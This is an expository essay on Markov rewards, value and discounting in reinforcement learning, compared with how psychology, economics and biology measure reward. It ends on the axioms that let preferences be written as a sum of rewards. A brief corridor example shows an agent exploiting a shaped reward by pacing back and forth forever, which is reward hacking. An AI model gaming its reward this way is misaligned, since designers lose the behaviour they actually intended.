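# Scalar reward as a measure of immediate worth, and what Markov rewards can and cannot represent

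## Reward, value and the Markov condition

A scalar reward is a single number that measures how good or bad the present situation is. Computer scientists, psychologists, biologists and economists all use such numbers, and they add them up to judge things that take time, such as a game, a life or an investment. Much of the theory of these sums comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act well from rewards. Most of that theory assumes that rewards are Markov, meaning that each one depends only on the present situation, the action and perhaps the next situation, not on earlier history. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable but restricts what rewards can represent. Researchers have looked for these limits using proofs, computer experiments and studies of people and animals.

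The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes an agent interacting with an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent is in a state and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. It receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it.

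The state here is a simplified description chosen by the modeller. It records only which of two levels the robot's charge is at, and leaves out where the cans are and how long the robot has been at work. States and actions can also be long lists of readings and settings, but the reward is always one number, so whoever defines it must decide how many cans a rescue is worth. Other fields call the same quantity payoff, gain, utility or (with the sign reversed) cost, as Sutton (2022) notes in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*.

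### From reward to value

To judge a course of events, the theory adds up its rewards and shrinks the later ones. The discount factor γ, a number usually between 0 and 1, sets the rate. If R₁ is the reward for acting now, R₂ the reward one step later and so on, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the present reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as the present one. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

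Chance usually affects the outcome, so the same policy can produce different returns on different occasions. The value of a policy from a given state is its expected return, which is the average of all the returns that could follow, weighted by their probabilities.

A household can buy a solar panel that costs 6,000 now, saves 800 a year for ten years, and then stops working. One step is one year and γ is 0.95. The immediate reward of buying is −6,000. The first year's saving counts for 800 × 0.95 = 760, the tenth year's for 800 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 479, and all ten together come to about 6,099. The value of buying is therefore about +99, compared with 0 for doing nothing, even though the immediate reward is large and negative.

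That +99 depends heavily on γ. The panel is worth +2,000 without discounting and about −1,310 at γ = 0.9, and its value changes sign at roughly γ = 0.947. A value combines a judgement about what happens each year with a judgement about how much later years matter, and nobody can recover the two from the total alone.

Sutton and Barto describe reward as what is good "in an immediate sense" and value as what is good "in the long run". Rewards are primary, since values are only predictions of them, but sensible choices are based on value. One of the textbook's examples shows that a cell's value can be lower or higher than the immediate reward for leaving it. An agent moves at random on a grid of 25 cells, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move out of cell A earns 10, and any move out of cell B earns 5. A has a value of 8.8, less than its reward,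 because the agent lands next to the edge and will probably bump into it. B has a value of 5.3, more than its reward, because the agent lands in a cell from which it can expect more reward than penalty.

The value of a state is the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Once the panel is on the roof, the household is in a state worth about 6,420, because the first saving is now the present reward and is not discounted. Discounting that value by one year gives 6,099, and subtracting the panel's price gives 99, as before.

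### The Markov condition

In reinforcement learning, the state is supposed to be a sufficient statistic of the next reward and the next state, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) write in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. This means that once the present state and action are known, knowing the past does not help predict either one. A Markov reward is therefore a function of the state, the action and at most the next state, which is the form given in the entry *Reward* in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining* (2017). A history-based reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that computing such a reward can require a complete memory of the past, which no bounded agent or observer has.

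Whether a reward is Markov depends on what the state includes. Suppose a forager walks between a stream and a berry bush, and we want to give +1 for eating berries from an unpicked bush and 0 for tugging at bare twigs. If the state is only the forager's location, the first and second attempts to pick berries have the same state, action and next state, even though the first should earn 1 and the second 0. A function can give only one number for each set of inputs, so no Markov reward defined on this state can give both rewards.

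The reward becomes Markov if the state also includes whether anyone has picked the bush. "At the bush, unpicked" and "at the bush, picked" are then different states, so the first can have a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. This changes the state but not the bush, the berries or the purpose of the reward, which is why *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the Markov property "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". In the solar panel example, the state must likewise include the panel's age as well as the fact of owning one, because a panel saves 800 in its fifth year and nothing in its fifteenth.

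Designers of learning systems routinely add memory to the state. Sutton describes a state as a summary of the interaction so far, and gives the example of a program that plays Atari video games, whose state may be the last four frames of the screen and the latest action. Adding memory can greatly increase the number of states, though. Remembering which of ten bushes have been picked means distinguishing 1,024 possible combinations.

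A state description can also contain enough information to predict movement but too little to define the reward. On a grid, the agent's coordinates determine where each move leads, but not which way round the grid the agent has been travelling. In a summary of their work on Markov reward for DeepMind's website, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) use this gap to build a task that no Markov reward on the coordinates can express. Whether Markov rewards can represent a given purpose therefore depends on how the state is defined.

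### Value as reward times visit count

Most proofs about what Markov rewards can and cannot do start from a second formula for value, which follows from the definitions in three steps.

The value of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards. Write the steps as t = 0, 1, 2, …, so that the reward for acting at step t carries the weight γᵗ. At step t the agent has some probability Pₜ(s,a) of being in state s and taking action a, which makes the expected reward at that step the sum of Pₜ(s,a) × R(s,a) over all pairs of state and action. The value is then

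V = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pₜ(s,a) R(s,a).

The last move is to regroup. Instead of going step by step and asking what each step pays, go pair by pair and ask how often the agent meets each pair. R(s,a) is the same number at every step, so it comes out of the sum over time:

V = Σₛ,ₐ R(s,a) ρ(s,a), where ρ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pₜ(s,a).

ρ(s,a) is the discounted visit count, or how often the policy is expected to take action a in state s, with later visits counting less. In vector notation, V = R·ρ. If the reward also depends on the next state, R(s,a) is its average over the possible next states. The terms of the sum can be regrouped by state-action pair because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Factoring R(s,a) out of the sum requires the Markov condition, because a history-based reward could give the same pair a reward of 1 on one visit and 0 on the next.

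Suppose a process alternates forever between two states, starting in the first. The agent is in the first state at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so that state has weight 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²). The second state's weight is γ times that. At γ = 0.9 the weights are 5.263 and 4.737. They add up to 10 because a reward of 1 in both states would have the value 1/(1−γ).

In an exercise in the textbook, an agent chooses between two loops of this kind. The left loop gives a reward of +1 on the way out and 0 on the way back, and the right loop gives 0 on the way out and +2 on the way back. We can compare the loops by multiplying each reward by its visit count.

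| γ | Weight on the way out | Weight on the way back | Value of left loop | Value of right loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 0.9 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 5.263 | 9.474 |

In a process that never ends, the discount weights always add up to 1/(1−γ), so adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to every value and doesn't change the ranking of policies. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary. If the process can end, adding a constant can change the ranking. For example, a robot that receives −1 for each step it spends in a maze has a reason to leave, but adding 2 to each of those rewards makes them +1 and gives it a reason to stay.

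A policy's value therefore depends on its behavior only through its visit counts. Two policies with the same visit counts have the same value under every Markov reward, but if their counts differ anywhere, some Markov reward gives them different values. If one policy's counts are halfway between those of two others, its value is also halfway between theirs under any Markov reward.

Suppose a diner orders fish or lentils on each of two evenings, and the only state is "at the table". One rule is to choose the first dish by coin toss and order it again on the second evening. Another is to choose the first dish the same way and then order the other dish. Under both rules, each dish has a probability of one half on each evening, so its visit count is 0.5 + 0.5γ. A diner who likes variety prefers the second rule, but no Markov reward defined on this state can represent that preference. (Both rules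 depend on the first evening's dish, so neither is strictly a policy, but the derivation also applies to them because it uses only the probabilities at each step.) Adding the first evening's dish to the state would let a Markov reward distinguish the two rules.

### The reward hypothesis and the case for Markov rewards

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can properly be understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", called the reward. Richard Sutton published the hypothesis on a web page in 2004, and Michael Littman later presented it in an online lecture; the slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) link to both. Bowling and colleagues date Littman's version to 2017, while *Three Dogmas* dates it to 2015. The 2018 textbook made the hypothesis part of the standard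 introduction to the field and illustrated it with examples. A robot learning to walk should be rewarded in proportion to its forward motion. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose.

The hypothesis as worded includes neither a discount factor nor the Markov condition, so a person can accept it and still doubt that Markov rewards are enough. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues compare it to the Church–Turing thesis in the theory of computation, a commitment that researchers make before they begin and then build on.

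Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic attempt to test the Markov version in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, and proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. Before the proofs, they give three reasons for concentrating on Markov rewards. These rewards are standard in their field, and rewards that depend on history become hard to learn as the history grows. The third reason applies well beyond the field. They state that computer science, psychology, biology and economics typically use reward as "a numerical proxy for the immediate worth of states of affairs", and give as examples what a solar panel costs to buy and how much a phenotype (an organism's observable traits) adds to fitness. They add that Markov rewards can represent this immediate worth intuitively and also let people reason about "combinations, sequences, or re-occurrences" of states of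 affairs.

The second sentence assumes "an appropriate way to describe states of affairs", and the berry bush shows why that condition matters. The claim about sequences and re-occurrences is easy to accept if the description is rich enough, but false if it is not. The first sentence is an empirical claim about how four disciplines use their numbers, but Abel and colleagues cite no work from any of them to support it.

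## What computer science, psychology, biology and economics measure as reward

We can test the claim by asking the same questions about the number each discipline uses as reward. What is being valued, in what unit, and over what period? Who or what assigns the number, and what evidence would show that it is wrong?

### Computer science: a number that a designer writes down

In reinforcement learning, whoever sets up the problem chooses the rewards. In an example from Abel and colleagues, Alice has a task in mind and must translate it into numbers for Bob, a learner who will do whatever brings him the most reward. The right numbers depend only on what she wants, and she may not know how bad a scuffed wall is compared with a dropped fork. The numbers have no unit, and doubling them all doubles every value without changing the ranking of policies. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative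 to the other rewards in the same problem. Each number covers one time step, which may be a fraction of a second for a robot and a day for a warehouse.

A reward both specifies the task and helps the agent learn it. Abel and colleagues credit this distinction to the computer scientist Jonathan Sorg. The two purposes can conflict. Suppose Alice wants an agent to leave a corridor by an exit 100 steps away, and she gives it a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. That specifies the task exactly. But an agent that starts at the closed end and moves at random needs 10,000 steps on average to reach the exit, and until then every reward is 0.

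Alice could also give a reward of 1 for each step towards the exit. The agent can then learn from its first steps, but the task has changed. With γ = 0.9 and the exit three steps away, walking straight out earns 1 + 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 3.52. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so the best policy is to pace the corridor. A reward of −1 for each step back would cut the value of pacing to about 0.53. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the general hazard that rewards for intermediate goals speed up learning but can lead an agent to pursue those goals for their own sake.

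*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates reward from fitness. A fitness function F scores an agent's entire history h with a single number, F(h). A reward function depends only on the agent's present state and drives its learning. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble F. In one of their simulations, it penalised thirst although F did not count drinking. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* makes a similar distinction between reward and utility. An agent's reward reflects a single moment and stands in for its utility, which can depend on the agent's whole history.

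Nothing inside the learning problem can show that a reward is wrong. An agent that paces the corridor has maximised the sum that Alice defined, and she discovers the error only when she sees the behaviour and dislikes it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents a standard like Alice's as a second, "true" reward, which gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences. The agent does not know this function and optimises an approximation to it. On this account, a good reward matches somebody's preferences, which economists study.

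### Psychology: what strengthens behaviour, and what feels good

The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever, and found that they escaped faster with practice. According to his law of effect, as he stated it in 1911, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an act in a situation if satisfaction follows it there. He defined a "satisfying state of affairs" by the animal's behavior, as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep.

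B. F. Skinner defined a reinforcer without reference to satisfaction, as any event that raises the rate of the behaviour it follows. The psychologist therefore measures lever presses per minute rather than anything about the food. An experimenter decides when to deliver a pellet, but the pellet counts as a reinforcer only if the animal then presses the lever more often.

This definition is open to the charge of circularity. If a rat presses a lever more often because pellets are reinforcers, and we know that pellets are reinforcers only because the rat presses the lever more often, then the law of effect cannot be false and explains nothing. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defines a reward as anything for which an animal will work, which raises the same problem.

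In 1950, Paul Meehl answered the charge that the law of effect is circular. A psychologist first shows that food pellets strengthen a rat's lever-pressing, then predicts that they will also strengthen other acts the rat can learn, such as pulling a chain or turning left in a maze. This prediction can fail, so the law is testable.

Meehl's reply works only to the extent that a reinforcer keeps its power from one situation to the next. David Premack found in 1962 that a reinforcer and the activity it reinforces can swap roles. Rats short of water ran in a wheel when running gave them access to a drink. Rats with plenty of water but little chance to run drank more when drinking unlocked the wheel. Which activity reinforced the other depended on what the rat had gone without, so no fixed number for drinking describes both groups. The state would have to include what the rat has recently lacked,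 just as the forager's state had to include whether anyone had picked the bush.

Psychologists have also used the word "reward" more broadly than computer scientists do. Sutton notes that they applied it to pleasing objects and events even when the pleasure came from an association with something more basic. A banknote is a reward in this sense, but in reinforcement learning it may have zero reward and a high value because it predicts food and shelter. Reinforcers also don't have to be quantities that can be added up. Skinner defined a reinforcer by its effect on how often an animal repeats a kind of act, which implies nothing about how the animal weighs a week of pellets against an hour of shocks.

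Psychologists also measure momentary pleasure or pain, usually by asking people to rate how they feel right now on a point scale, so the person having the experience assigns the number. Facial expressions and bodily signs can cast doubt on a sincere rating, but it is hard to say what would prove it wrong.

Pleasure and the power to attract behaviour usually go together, but the psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have separated them in rats. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human infants do, and researchers score these reactions as signs of "liking". Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, no longer feed themselves, yet they still react normally to the taste of sugar. Berridge concludes that they have lost "wanting" but kept "liking". Sugar's worth to these rats is therefore close to zero when measured by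 effort but unchanged when measured by their facial reactions.

*Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* defines rewards as objects or events that generate approach and consumption, produce learning, represent good outcomes of economic decisions and engage positive feelings. One object often does all of these, but sugar does only some for Berridge's rats, and the definition leaves unclear whether sugar is still a reward for them. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* instead separates pleasure, learning and motivation, and attributes some of the historical confusion to how common the word "reward" is.

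### Economics: from pleasure to choice

Economists began with pleasure too. In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that a pleasure counts for more or less depending on its intensity and duration, its certainty, its nearness in time, the chance that further pleasure or pain will follow, and the number of people it reaches. Several of these have counterparts in reinforcement learning. Certainty corresponds to weighting by probability, and nearness to the discount factor. The chance of later pleasure or pain belongs to value rather than reward, and Bentham remarked that it was not strictly a property of the pleasure. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) describes pleasure and pain as the utilitarian's reward signal, and adds that people dispute how far ahead to count in both utilitarianism and reinforcement learning.

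In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. He imagined an instrument, the hedonimeter, that would record someone's pleasure from moment to moment. The area under its curve would be the person's total happiness over the period.

Such totals require more than a ranking of moments. Suppose the two hours of one afternoon are rated 2 and 7, and those of another are rated 5 and 5. The second afternoon has the higher total, 10 against 9. But if we trust only the order of the ratings, we could also square them, since squaring positive numbers keeps their order. The first afternoon then has the higher total, 53 against 50. Anyone who adds up pleasures assumes that a one-point difference in rating represents the same difference in pleasure everywhere on the scale.

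Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937 to measure utility from spending instead. He supposed that a person chooses a spending plan to maximise a discounted sum, u(c₁) + γu(c₂) + γ²u(c₃) + …, where c₁ is what she spends in the first period and u(c₁) is the utility of spending it. This sum has the same form as the return. Each term depends only on the spending in its own period, so earlier spending doesn't affect the utility of later spending. Samuelson called the assumption arbitrary and denied that utility in this sense had any connection with welfare.

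Suppose a person has 300 to spend over two years, with no interest, and spends 160 in the first year and 140 in the second. If she is maximising Samuelson's sum, she cannot gain by moving a small amount from one year to the other, so u′(160) = γu′(140), where u′ is the extra utility per extra unit of spending. Her choice gives some information about u but does not determine it. If utility is the logarithm of spending, γ must be 0.875, and if it is the square root, γ must be about 0.935. Economists call this the problem of identification, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls it the defining challenge for researchers who work with observed choices.

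On the revealed-preference view, which Samuelson launched a year later, utility only summarizes choices. Tea having more utility than coffee for someone just means that she chooses tea when she could have either. No assignment of one number to each drink can fit inconsistent choices, such as tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. But if her choices are consistent, her later feelings can't show that the numbers are wrong, because the numbers describe only what she chooses.

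*Reinforcement Learning: A Brief Guide for Philosophers of Mind* (Haas, 2022) contrasts neoclassical economics with neuroeconomics, the study of choice through brain activity. In neoclassical economics, people choose as if they were maximising an internal quantity. Neuroeconomists hold that the brain really assigns such values and uses them as a common currency to compare unlike things. They typically infer a person's values from their choices, then look for neural signals that match. This gives them a second test of the inferred values, which revealed-preference theory lacks but doesn't need.

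Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin gave the two economic traditions separate names in 1997. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, moment by moment, and under certain conditions one can add up the moments, as Edgeworth wanted. If someone chooses a larger house with a long commute and then rates most hours of her week lower than before, the house has the higher decision utility but the lower experienced utility. Kahneman and his colleagues can call this choice a mistake, as they can when people choose by their memory of a pain and so end up with more of it, but on the revealed-preference view neither choice is a mistake.

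### Biology: offspring over a lifetime

In its simplest version, fitness is the expected number of offspring that an organism with a given trait will leave over its lifetime. Births and deaths determine this number without anyone assigning it, and biologists estimate it by counting them. If an estimate implies that the trait should spread and it doesn't, that is evidence against the estimate.

Fitness has also been called circular, because the fittest survive and we know they are the fittest because they survive. Susan Mills and John Beatty replied in 1979 that fitness is a propensity, the number of offspring an organism is disposed to leave, which may differ from the number it actually leaves. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor leaves more offspring even though it was no fitter.

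Biologists can turn a lifetime total of offspring into measures of immediate worth by splitting it into seasons. Ronald Fisher did so in 1930 with his concept of reproductive value, the number of offspring an animal of a given age is still expected to have. If a bird raises 2 chicks each year and then has a probability of 0.5 of surviving to the next season, its reproductive value at the start of a season in a population of constant size is 2 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + … = 4. The number of chicks raised in a season acts as the reward, and the probability of survival as the discount factor.

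Suppose the bird could raise 3 chicks this year, but that doing so would cut its chance of surviving the coming winter to 0.2. The total would be 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8, so the bird would raise more chicks this season but fewer on average over its lifetime. If the population grows by 10 per cent a year, a chick born later makes up a smaller share of it, so biologists divide the weight of each chick by 1.1 for every year of delay. Both plans then come to about 3.67. Discounting in this model comes entirely from mortality and population growth, not from impatience.

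Birds produce no offspring for most of their lives, so biologists who study how they feed or avoid danger need a proxy for the number of offspring. A common one is energy gained per hour. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) measures payoffs in units of fitness and suggests the number of days alive, or of days in a reproductive state, as proxies. A proxy is wrong when increasing it does not increase the number of offspring. For instance, if a bird needs 5 units of energy to survive the night, a certain 4 units is worse than an even chance of 6 or nothing, even though the gamble yields only 3 units on average.

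Fitness also doesn't specify what an animal responds to from one minute to the next. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that standard theory lets the designer decide what counts as rewarding, so it doesn't explain what is rewarding to a living being. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014 that the reward for an action is the amount by which it brings the body closer to its set points, such as a normal level of blood sugar. If an animal is 3 units below its set point and a meal adds 2, the distance falls from 3 to 1 and the reward is +2. The same meal eaten at the set point overshoots by 2, and the reward is −2. This reward is Markov as long as the state includes blood sugar.

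An animal has many set points, and researchers disagree about whether one number can cover them all. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) grants that evolution optimises for one thing, reproductive fitness, but argues that the organisms it produces have several objectives at every level that can't be reduced to one. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think the problem is lethal limits rather than the number of drives, since a formula can combine the distances from many set points into one number. No surplus of water makes up for a fatal body temperature, so a drive works more like a condition to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. They add that set points come from evolution, so a theory based on them still has to explain their origin.

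### One form, several quantities

Psychology and biology each need two rows in a comparison. The pleasure row also covers the older economics of Bentham and Edgeworth.

| Quantity | What it values | Unit | Stretch of time | Who or what sets it | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science: reward | A state, or an action taken in it | None | One time step | The designer | Behaviour that the designer did not want |
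| Psychology: reinforcer | An event that follows an act | Change in response rate | The occasions after the event | The animal's later behaviour | Failure to strengthen other acts |
| Psychology: pleasure or pain | A moment of experience | Points on a scale | A moment | The person who has the experience | Conflict with other signs of feeling |
| Economics: utility from choices | One period's spending, or any option | None | One period for Samuelson, otherwise as long as the option lasts | The economist, from choices | Inconsistent choices |
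| Biology: fitness | An inherited trait | Expected offspring | A lifetime | Births and deaths | The trait fails to spread as predicted |
| Biology: proxy for fitness | Feeding or staying alive | Joules, days | Minutes to seasons | The biologist | More of it does not bring more offspring |

Abel and colleagues are right that the disciplines share a form, which is older than reinforcement learning. Fisher discounted future offspring in 1930, and Samuelson discounted future utility in 1937. Sutton also regards additive reward as standard across many disciplines, including economics, psychology and neuroscience. The phrase "immediate worth" fits Samuelson's single-period utility and Edgeworth's momentary pleasure, and it fits the number of chicks produced in a season reasonably well.

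Immediate worth describes the examples from Abel and colleagues less well. The cost of a solar panel is immediate, but money is only a proxy for worth. If utility is the logarithm of a household's savings, paying 6,000 reduces utility about fifteen times as much for a household with 10,000 as for one with 100,000. The fitness benefit of a phenotype is an expected total over a lifetime, so in reinforcement learning terms it is a value rather than a reward. A phenotype such as a habit of feeding at dawn is also closer to a policy than to a state of affairs. Sutton links "utility" to both reward and value, since he lists it among the other names for reward but also writes that economists call value functions "utility functions".

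In computer science, a designer chooses a reward and the agent's behaviour follows from it, whereas a revealed-preference economist observes behaviour and infers the reward. Rawat describes these as two cultures, one of control and one of inference. Engineers usually take the objective as given and ask how to achieve it, while economists focus on estimating it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models, combines the two. Engineers fit a reward function to people's choices between outputs, as an economist might, and then train a model to maximise it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a tension in this combination, because the mathematics comes from control problems with one objective, while the fitted function has to represent the desires of many people.

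The direction affects what a proof about Markov rewards would mean. If no Markov reward can express Alice's task, she has to enrich the state or find another way to instruct Bob. An economist who finds that no Markov reward can reproduce a person's choices learns that the person does not maximise a sum of such rewards.

### What, if anything, is the reward in us?

Many cognitive scientists and some philosophers now use reinforcement learning as a model of the human mind, so they need to say what its reward function corresponds to in people. People don't receive points for eating an apple or hugging a friend. Haas takes up what Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield called the paradox of reward, which is that people get only sensations from the world and their brains have to work out what those sensations are worth. She assumes that minds unconsciously assign rewards to sensations, but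 takes no position on how. She also notes that reinforcement learning can be a useful theory even if the brain does not literally run its algorithms.

Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports an argument from a 2023 discussion between Sutton and Haas that pleasure, the obvious candidate for reward, is only a biological signal of reward and value, as is pain. These signals can diverge from what they signal, as when an athlete trains through pain. Sutton and Haas disagreed about the exact relationship. *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* also treats pleasure as a way of learning which outcomes are worth pursuing, and not normally as the goal itself.

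In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) explains why the question is hard. In the standard theory, reward is both the number that updates the agent's estimates and the thing the agent tries to obtain. In people, whatever updates the estimates has to be simple enough to be innate, such as a response to sugar or injury, but what a person tries to obtain has to be something that could be the point of their efforts.

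De Font-Reaulx rejects two existing answers. Nativists identify reward with innate signals triggered by food, sex or bodily harm. This fits the learning role, but it makes science and love mere means of producing those signals, and it implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them directly. Others identify reward with achieving the goals people acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This fits the second role, but people must learn new goals, and learning already requires something to aim at.

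He proposes that a reward signal is evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind tries to maximise basic value, not the signal. He compares this with sight, where light on the retina is evidence of an object's distance but is not the distance itself. An artificially produced signal is then like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. Reflection can also correct an estimate of basic value directly. For example, someone who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

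In the formal version, a parameter θ that the agent never observes fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent receives only signals of this value. If the signals are correct on average for every such step, an ordinary learning rule still arrives at the right values, given standard assumptions. But an agent whose signals are systematically misleading will learn the wrong values, for example if its basic value lies in healthy eating but its signals track sugar.

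This proposal handles the artificial button well, but it is hard to test. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as whatever number in the mind regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes our estimates of it accurate. If motivation is the only evidence for basic value, and basic value is supposed to explain motivation, the explanation is close to the circularity that Meehl had to avoid. A reply like Meehl's would need a way to find a person's basic value in one setting and use it to predict her choices in another.

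Sripada explains acquired goals differently in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk at the same symposium in May 2026. He argues that biology fixes a basis for forming attachments, and experience determines what a person becomes attached to. A boy who enjoys athletic displays and the company of his father and friends may become a fan of the Detroit Lions, and the team's wins and losses then produce reward signals of their own. This avoids the regress, because the basis for attachment is not itself a learned goal. Sripada concludes that learning cannot change the reward function at its root. De Font-Reaulx likewise holds that basic value never changes and only our estimates of it do.

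Haas is more concerned with how reward relates to desire. Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly had identified desires with states of the brain's reward system, which explains wanting something for its own sake but not wanting it as a means. Haas adds expected value to the account. On her view, a person can desire both to drink coffee, which may be rewarding in itself, and to grind the beans, which is valuable only because it leads to the drink. De Font-Reaulx rejects a sharp division between ends and means, because he thinks every motivation tracks expected basic value.

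In de Font-Reaulx's model, basic value is Markov once θ is fixed, so any limit on what Markov rewards can express still applies when basic value replaces the signal.

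## Axioms under which preferences can be written as a sum of rewards

A designer who turns her wishes into rewards and an economist who infers utilities from choices both need numbers that match someone's preferences. A representation theorem lists conditions on preferences, called axioms, and states that some assignment of numbers reproduces any preferences that satisfy them, even if the person has no numbers in mind. Usually the converse also holds, so preferences that violate even one axiom cannot be represented by such numbers.

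Consistent choices between drinks only rank them, which is not enough to justify adding the numbers we assign to them. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences between gambles also make the gaps between those numbers meaningful.

### The four classical axioms

The lottery pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A ≿ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good. In the examples, someone compares a week in the mountains, a week at the sea and a week at home.

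- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. She may like the mountains and the sea equally, but she cannot lack a view.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. If she prefers the mountains to the sea and the sea to home, she prefers the mountains to home.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0 and below 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C. If she prefers the mountains to the sea, she also prefers a coin toss between the mountains and home to a coin toss between the sea and home.
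- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p. Some gamble between the mountains and home is exactly as good to her as the sea.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and for which the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to construct u. The mountains, her favourite, get a utility of 1, and home gets a utility of 0. By continuity, she is indifferent between the sea and some gamble on the mountains or home. If the mountains have a probability of 0.7 in that gamble, the sea has a utility of 0.7. By independence, the gamble can replace the sea in any larger lottery. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the mountains and a 40 per cent chance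 of the sea is therefore as good as one with an 88 per cent chance of the mountains and a 12 per cent chance of home, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, which is also the lottery's average utility.

Squaring these utilities would keep the three weeks in the same order but lower the sea to 0.49. A 60 per cent chance of the mountains would then have a higher expected utility than the sea, which misrepresents her preferences because she prefers the sea. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

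### A reward that is too easy to find

The outcomes that matter for reward are whole courses of events. Bowling and colleagues call an observation and the action that follows it a transition, and a finite sequence of transitions a history. They apply the four axioms to lotteries over all finite histories. They write h·t for the history h followed by the transition t, t·h for t followed by h, and ε for the empty history.

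The four axioms then give every history a utility, and a reward follows at once. Let the reward for t after history h be the amount by which t raises the utility:

r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards along a history, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving u of the whole history minus u(ε). The total therefore ranks histories as u does, without discounting. If the diner who likes variety assigns a utility of 1 to one dinner of either kind, 2 to two different dinners, and 1.5 to the same dinner twice, then lentils after fish earn a reward of 1 and fish after fish earns 0.5.

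This makes the reward hypothesis true of any preferences that satisfy the four axioms, but the result is weak because the reward only restates the utility function as a series of increments. If ten transitions are possible at each step, there are ten billion histories of ten steps, and each may need its own reward value. A Markov reward on the same transitions has only ten values. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to get from the history-dependent reward to a Markov one.

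### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom compares the sizes of preferences, using lotteries instead of numerical utilities. Suppose someone prefers A to B by exactly as much as she prefers C to D. Then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides shows that she is indifferent between two coin tosses, ½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C. Lotteries with unequal probabilities can similarly express that one difference is 0.9 times another.

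Temporal γ-indifference uses this to describe what happens when the same transition comes before two different histories. Each transition t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B over histories,

[1/(1+γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1+γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A.

In utilities this is much shorter:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

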